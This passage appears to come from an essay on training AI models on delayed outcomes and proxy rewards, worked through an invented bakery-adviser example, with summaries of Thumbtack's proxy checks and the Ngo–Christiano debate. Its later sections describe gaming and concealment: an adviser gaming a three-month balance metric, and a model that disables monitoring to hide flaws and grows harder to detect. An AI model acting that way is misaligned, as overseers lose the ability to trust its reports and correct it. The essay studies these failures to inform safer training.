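| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

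The two chatbots did equally well on immediate ratings, but training had changed how those ratings related to the quality of people's purchases. For the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, people who were happier after the conversation tended to have made better purchases. For the other chatbot, the researchers found no significant relationship between happiness and purchase quality.

The method depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that it can contain errors without rewarding the chatbot for misleading users, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence the simulated consequence. That condition removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from the errors, as it did from the wrong lay-off figure in the earlier example.

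The shop was also an easy case because the consequence was listed in a table of product features. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query may not capture cause and effect in complex processes with many stages. Simulating two years of a bakery is one such process.

### Choosing among proxies

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of checks for picking a proxy before training on it. The researchers work at the online marketplace Thumbtack and needed to choose which of about five push notifications to send each user, but the result that matters, a conversion such as a purchase or booking, takes 30 days to measure. They used a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one of several actions for a user and learns from the reward that follows.

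Their most important check is whether the proxy ranks the actions in the right order. A proxy can fail this check even if users with a high proxy also have good outcomes. In simulated data, Lee and colleagues built a proxy whose correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across actions. A program that maximized it settled on the worst action and did 50% worse than choosing at random. The bank balance in the invented adviser example has the same defect.

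On the real notifications, the reward already in use was a same-day signal that was positively correlated with conversions across users. Across the five notifications, however, its rank correlation with conversions was about −0.8, and it became positive when the signal was measured over a longer window. With so few notifications, chance would produce an order at least this wrong about one time in 15, so Lee and colleagues treat the result only as a warning sign. In a later test, a one-day reward would again have promoted notifications that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. That test didn't improve the company's overall results, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the notifications barely differing from one another.

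They also check how often the proxy gives a signal. In another simulation, two rewards favoured the best action, but one was available for every user and the other for only 10%. The two scored equally in a single evaluation on past data. When the program learned as it went along, the frequent reward was ahead by up to 50 percentage points early on. If the two rank advice equally well, the adviser's developer should therefore prefer balances that arrive automatically from every firm's accounts to a survey that one owner in ten answers.

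Delay also slows training. When the reward arrived after 14 days, the simulated program had not settled on the best policy within 60 days. A three-month bank balance would give the adviser no feedback for its first three months. With a twelve-month balance, she would see more of the breakdowns but wait four times as long for each round of training.

If the developer has many past experiments, she might look for a proxy whose effects match the effects on survival. This can go wrong when the experiments are small. Suppose she has run 20 trials of messages that do nothing. In some trials, one group will by chance have more struggling firms, and so both lower balances and fewer survivors. Across the 20 trials, messages that appear to raise balances will also appear to raise survival. To correct for this, Sigerson and colleagues describe randomly splitting the firms in each trial into two halves,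 then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on survival in the other, so that the chance differences no longer match.

Checking whether a proxy ranks actions correctly requires late outcomes for at least a few of them. Workshop participants agreed that a platform cannot validate a proxy without running some long experiments, and most thought that a proxy works only for experiments of the same kind. If the developer measured the two-year effects of five kinds of advice and found that bank balance ranked them correctly, she would have reason to trust it for those five. She could let training choose only among them until later outcomes arrive, and then correct the reward. That would exclude the advice to skip maintenance, but also any good advice she hasn't tested.

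## Training on outcomes that arrive months later

The developer can train on an early estimate of which firms will survive and revise it later, instead of waiting to learn which ones did.

A 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra about Alex, an imaginary model that learns from human feedback, started an online discussion of this idea. In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, she wrote that even if an episode lasts only an hour, she expected the company training Alex to want its reward "computed as far after the fact as possible", because late information teaches the model to plan further ahead. The company could train on its best guess of the reward at once and revise it as more information came in.

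For the invented adviser, the procedure would look like this:

1. When a conversation ends, the developer predicts the firm's chance of survival. She trains on the difference between this and the prediction from before the conversation.
2. She stores the owner's request, the adviser's message, the message's propensity and the reward she gave.
3. After three months she sees the firm's bank balance, makes a new prediction and trains on the stored message again, using the change in the prediction as the reward.
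4. After two years she does this once more, with the real outcome (1 or 0) in place of a prediction.

Suppose the predicted chance that the firm survives is 75% before the conversation and 77% after it, so the message gets 2 points. Three months later the firm has plenty of cash and the prediction rises to 90%, which adds 13 points. If the firm then closes, the message loses 90 points. The total is −75, which is the outcome (0) minus the original prediction (75). The intermediate predictions always cancel, so an error in one of them doesn't change the total.

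A provisional reward still affects the model before it is revised. In the earlier example, advice to skip maintenance looked 6 points better than no advice after three months but was 4 points worse after two years. The final revision would subtract 10 points on average, but for the 21 months before that, training would have pushed the adviser towards advice that closes firms.

### Correcting for a model that has changed

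By the time the revision arrives, the model is different. A stored message reflects what the old version tended to say, so the developer has to reweight it:

update ∝ [π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)] × (R_new − R_old) × ∇ log π_now(a|s).

Here π_then is the policy that sent message a in situation s, π_now is the policy she is training, and R_old and R_new are the rewards before and after the revision. If the current model would send the message twice as often as the old one did, the message counts twice as much. To calculate π_now, she has to give the owner's original request to the current model, so she can't make this correction if, for privacy reasons, she has deleted the request.

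The reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the old adviser told 20 of 1,000 firms to skip maintenance and 980 to cut costs, while the current one would tell 600 to skip maintenance and 400 to cut costs. Each of the 20 then counts as 30 firms, and each of the 980 counts as 0.41. By the usual formula for unequal weights, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 old conversations are about as informative as 55 new ones.

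Reweighting by exact wording makes this much worse. If the current model gives each token of a 200-token message a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the message gets a weight of about 1 in 28,500. It is better to reweight by kind of advice, as with the logged probabilities earlier.

Revising the reward also does not remove its noise. A firm's survival contains only about 0.0026 bits of information about the advice, no matter when the developer learns whether the firm survived.

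### Ngo and Christiano on slow feedback

In 2021, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano disagreed in an online discussion about how far training could use slow feedback. Christiano had argued that AI systems chosen by trial and error might steer the world towards whatever is easy to measure. Ngo doubted that trial and error could work for goals that play out over months. He asked how anyone would train a system on whether a type of extortion would get it arrested a few months later.

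Ngo distinguished feedback cheap enough for training from feedback good enough to judge a system already in use. He expected developers to spend several orders of magnitude more on evaluating one deployment than on one training example. For the most powerful systems, he imagined thousands of people spending years analysing the effects. A model that had never trained on this expensive feedback would be unlikely to have learned to game it.

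He also thought that trial and error over a year was too slow to shape models much, because people get nearly all their improvements from deliberate design and from tests that take days or weeks. So he expected developers to train models on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the skills transferring to longer tasks.

Christiano agreed that the distinction was useful but expected a much smaller gap. He thought it was quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Developers might also need only enough late judgments to train a model that predicts them, and could then use its predictions as the training signal. He argued that if training can handle feedback delays from a second to a month, it already covers six orders of magnitude, and extending to two years adds only about one more. He thought it was close to 50/50 whether consequences over useful horizons would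 be too expensive to train on.

With ten thousand plans, half of them randomly chosen to include the cost-cutting advice, the developer could reliably detect an effect on survival as small as about 2.4 percentage points. She would find the 5-point effect of the advice, but not the half-point effect of a single message. Historical plans weren't randomly assigned, though. Managers chose them for reasons that may also have affected how their firms did.

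Christiano's predictor would avoid the wait, but it might give a model long-term aims just as real outcomes would. In a comment on a later essay, collected in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, benedelman considered an agent rewarded for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions instead of the actual ones. The commenter called this a possible middle ground between short-term and long-term systems, but thought it closer to the long-term kind. If the predictor is accurate enough to identify a step that will help later, the agent can plan around that step from the start. An adviser trained on predicted two-year survival could therefore learn to plan two years ahead, even if each of its episodes lasted ten minutes.

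So far, public practice looks more like what Ngo expected. No laboratory appears to have published a paper or system card (the report that accompanies a new model) that describes training a language model on real consequences that took weeks or months to arrive. Cursor's five-hour cycle uses mostly feedback from the first hour. At Thumbtack, where a conversion takes 30 days to measure, the reward was a same-day signal. But laboratories disclose little about their rewards, so some may use later outcomes. Christiano was also arguing about what developers could do, so the lack of published examples doesn't refute him.

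### Results about a model that is gone

By the time the first group of firms reaches two years, the developer will probably be selling a different model. If she released a new version every seven weeks, she would release about 15 in that time.

If 1,000 new firms consult the adviser every month, the developer still gets 1,000 new outcomes a month after the first two years, each from a firm advised two years earlier. The delay matters because the adviser can give harmful advice for two years before the first results arrive. Suppose training on bank balances had led the adviser to tell every firm to skip maintenance. By the time the first group reached two years, 24,000 firms would have received that advice, and about 960 of them would close because of it.

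Some of what she learns will still apply to a newer model, especially findings about kinds of advice. Skipping maintenance wears out ovens whichever model recommends it, so she can expect similar harm if the new model still recommends it. She can check whether it does by giving it the stored requests and counting how often it gives the same advice, without waiting for outcomes or involving any firms.

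The size of an effect carries over less well to a new adviser, because it depends on what else the adviser does. If the new adviser always sends the warning about lay-offs and the old one never did, the old estimate of the cost-cutting advice's effect will be too low by almost half.

The average effect of the old version as a whole is the least useful result for training, but it still helps someone decide whether to offer AI advisers.

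The predictor carries over too, as long as the early signs of closure that it learned from old firms still mean the same thing.

### Forecasts

A late outcome is much easier to use when the model only has to predict it. Suppose the developer asks a model for the probability that the bakery will still be trading in two years. She can grade its answer p with the reward

−(p − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the bakery survives and 0 if it closes. If its true chance of survival is q, the average reward is −q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest when p equals q. For a bakery with a 75% chance, a forecast of 75% loses 0.1875 on average, and a forecast of 90% loses 0.21. The model does best by giving the probability it really expects.

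The developer doesn't have to ask how the bakery would have done under a different forecast, because the forecast doesn't change what happens to it. A rent increase that closes the bakery makes it hard to tell what effect advice had, but it is one of the risks a forecaster has to allow for.

Resolved questions also go out of date more slowly than outcomes of advice. The outcome of a piece of advice is tied to the model that gave the advice, but a developer can use a resolved question to grade any model that doesn't yet know the answer. If a new model's training data ends in March and she trains it in September, she can use questions that resolved during those six months, including ones first asked two years earlier. She has to give the model only information from before the forecast date. An article updated after the bakery closed would give away the answer, and the model would learn to look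 for such clues instead of forecasting.

Outcomes from the same period also tend to move together, because one recession can close thousands of firms. If the correlation between any two firms' outcomes is only 0.01, then by the formula for randomizing whole towns, 10,000 firms in one economy provide about as much information as 99 independent firms about how often firms fail. The 10,000 firms are more useful for learning which firms are likely to fail.

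The forecaster's advantage disappears if people act on the forecast. If a bank sees a prediction that the bakery will probably close and cancels the bakery's overdraft, the bakery may close because of the prediction. The forecast then gets a high reward for an outcome it helped to cause, and the developer again has to work out what would have happened without the forecast.

A model that forecasts outcomes well can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of advice. If it were trained on the confounded records, and its only input were whether each firm got the cost-cutting advice, its forecasts would be right on average. But the difference between its forecasts for firms with and without the advice would be the same false 13-point harm as before.

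### Labelling harm that turns up late

Late information is especially valuable when it reveals harm. Suppose the adviser learns to tell owners to hold back payments to suppliers until just after the three-month balance is measured. A year later, suppliers complain, and the developer finds out. She labels the messages harmful and trains on them with a negative reward.

In the discussion with Cotra, a commenter called Not Relevant compared this to how people who discover they have made a bad mistake become less likely to repeat it in the same situation. Cotra replied that this has the same effect as changing the original reward. She argued that because the correction comes from something people noticed long after the action, it pushes the model to care about the longer run.

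Not Relevant accepted this, but was not yet persuaded that the model's longer-term aim would be harmful, because it could be a longer-term version of making people happy. Peter McCluskey, replying to Cotra's proposal to revise rewards, worried that a model that typically cared about outcomes months away would be somewhat close to a major danger.

A third commenter, cfoster0, questioned the idea that a model comes to care about reward itself. When a model chooses an action, the reward doesn't exist yet and may not have a definite value. Training can more easily reinforce a response to something the model can see at that moment. By that reasoning, the adviser might learn to dislike late payments, which appear in the conversation, and learn nothing about the developer's checks.

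The developer can't tell from her labels whether a model has stopped giving harmful advice or has only stopped giving advice whose harm she would discover within a year. Both models behave identically on every example she has labelled, so training rewards them equally. Suppose that among 100 candidate versions of the adviser, 90 give harmful advice whose effects appear within a year, 5 give harmful advice whose effects take three years to appear, and 5 give no harmful advice. A one-year check removes the 90, which lowers the share of harmful versions from 95% to 50%, but it leaves the 5 harmful versions that are hardest to find.

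These versions needn't be hiding anything on purpose, but a capable model could also learn to hide its faults. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which a model, also called Alex, disables monitoring systems to conceal flaws in its work. The developers catch some of this and train against it, which makes Alex better at avoiding whatever they could plausibly catch. Each round leaves Alex with a more patient or harder-to-detect version of the same strategy, until the developers see no misbehaviour at all. They could pause, but they keep going because they want useful work from the model.

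A company seems likely to notice faults that cost it money, because concealment is difficult, some of it would fail, and a company that depends on its AI has good reason to investigate when something goes wrong. But if the company trains away each fault it finds, it repeats the process that left only the hidden faults behind.

How much this matters depends on whether the adviser can influence the evidence. Advice to skip maintenance is bad, but nobody is concealing it, and an oven will eventually break as a result, so late labels should work well against it. The adviser could affect the accounts that owners share by suggesting when to record their bills, but it would have a harder time changing a public register of closed firms. The developer should therefore prefer the register, even though it gives her less information and she gets it later.

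She can also keep some late evidence out of training, since, as Ngo points out, a model is unlikely to game a measure it never trained on. For example, she could pay accountants to examine a random sample of firms every year and never use their findings as rewards. If a fault affects 1% of firms, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one firm with the fault, though the accountants would still have to recognize it.

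If the accountants find a fault, she will want to train it away, but the sample would then stop being independent evidence about that fault. She could instead look for what produced the fault, such as the reward for three-month balances, and change that. Even then, releasing only the versions that pass selects for versions the accountants can't find faults in. But with one review a year, that selection is far weaker than training on every conversation.
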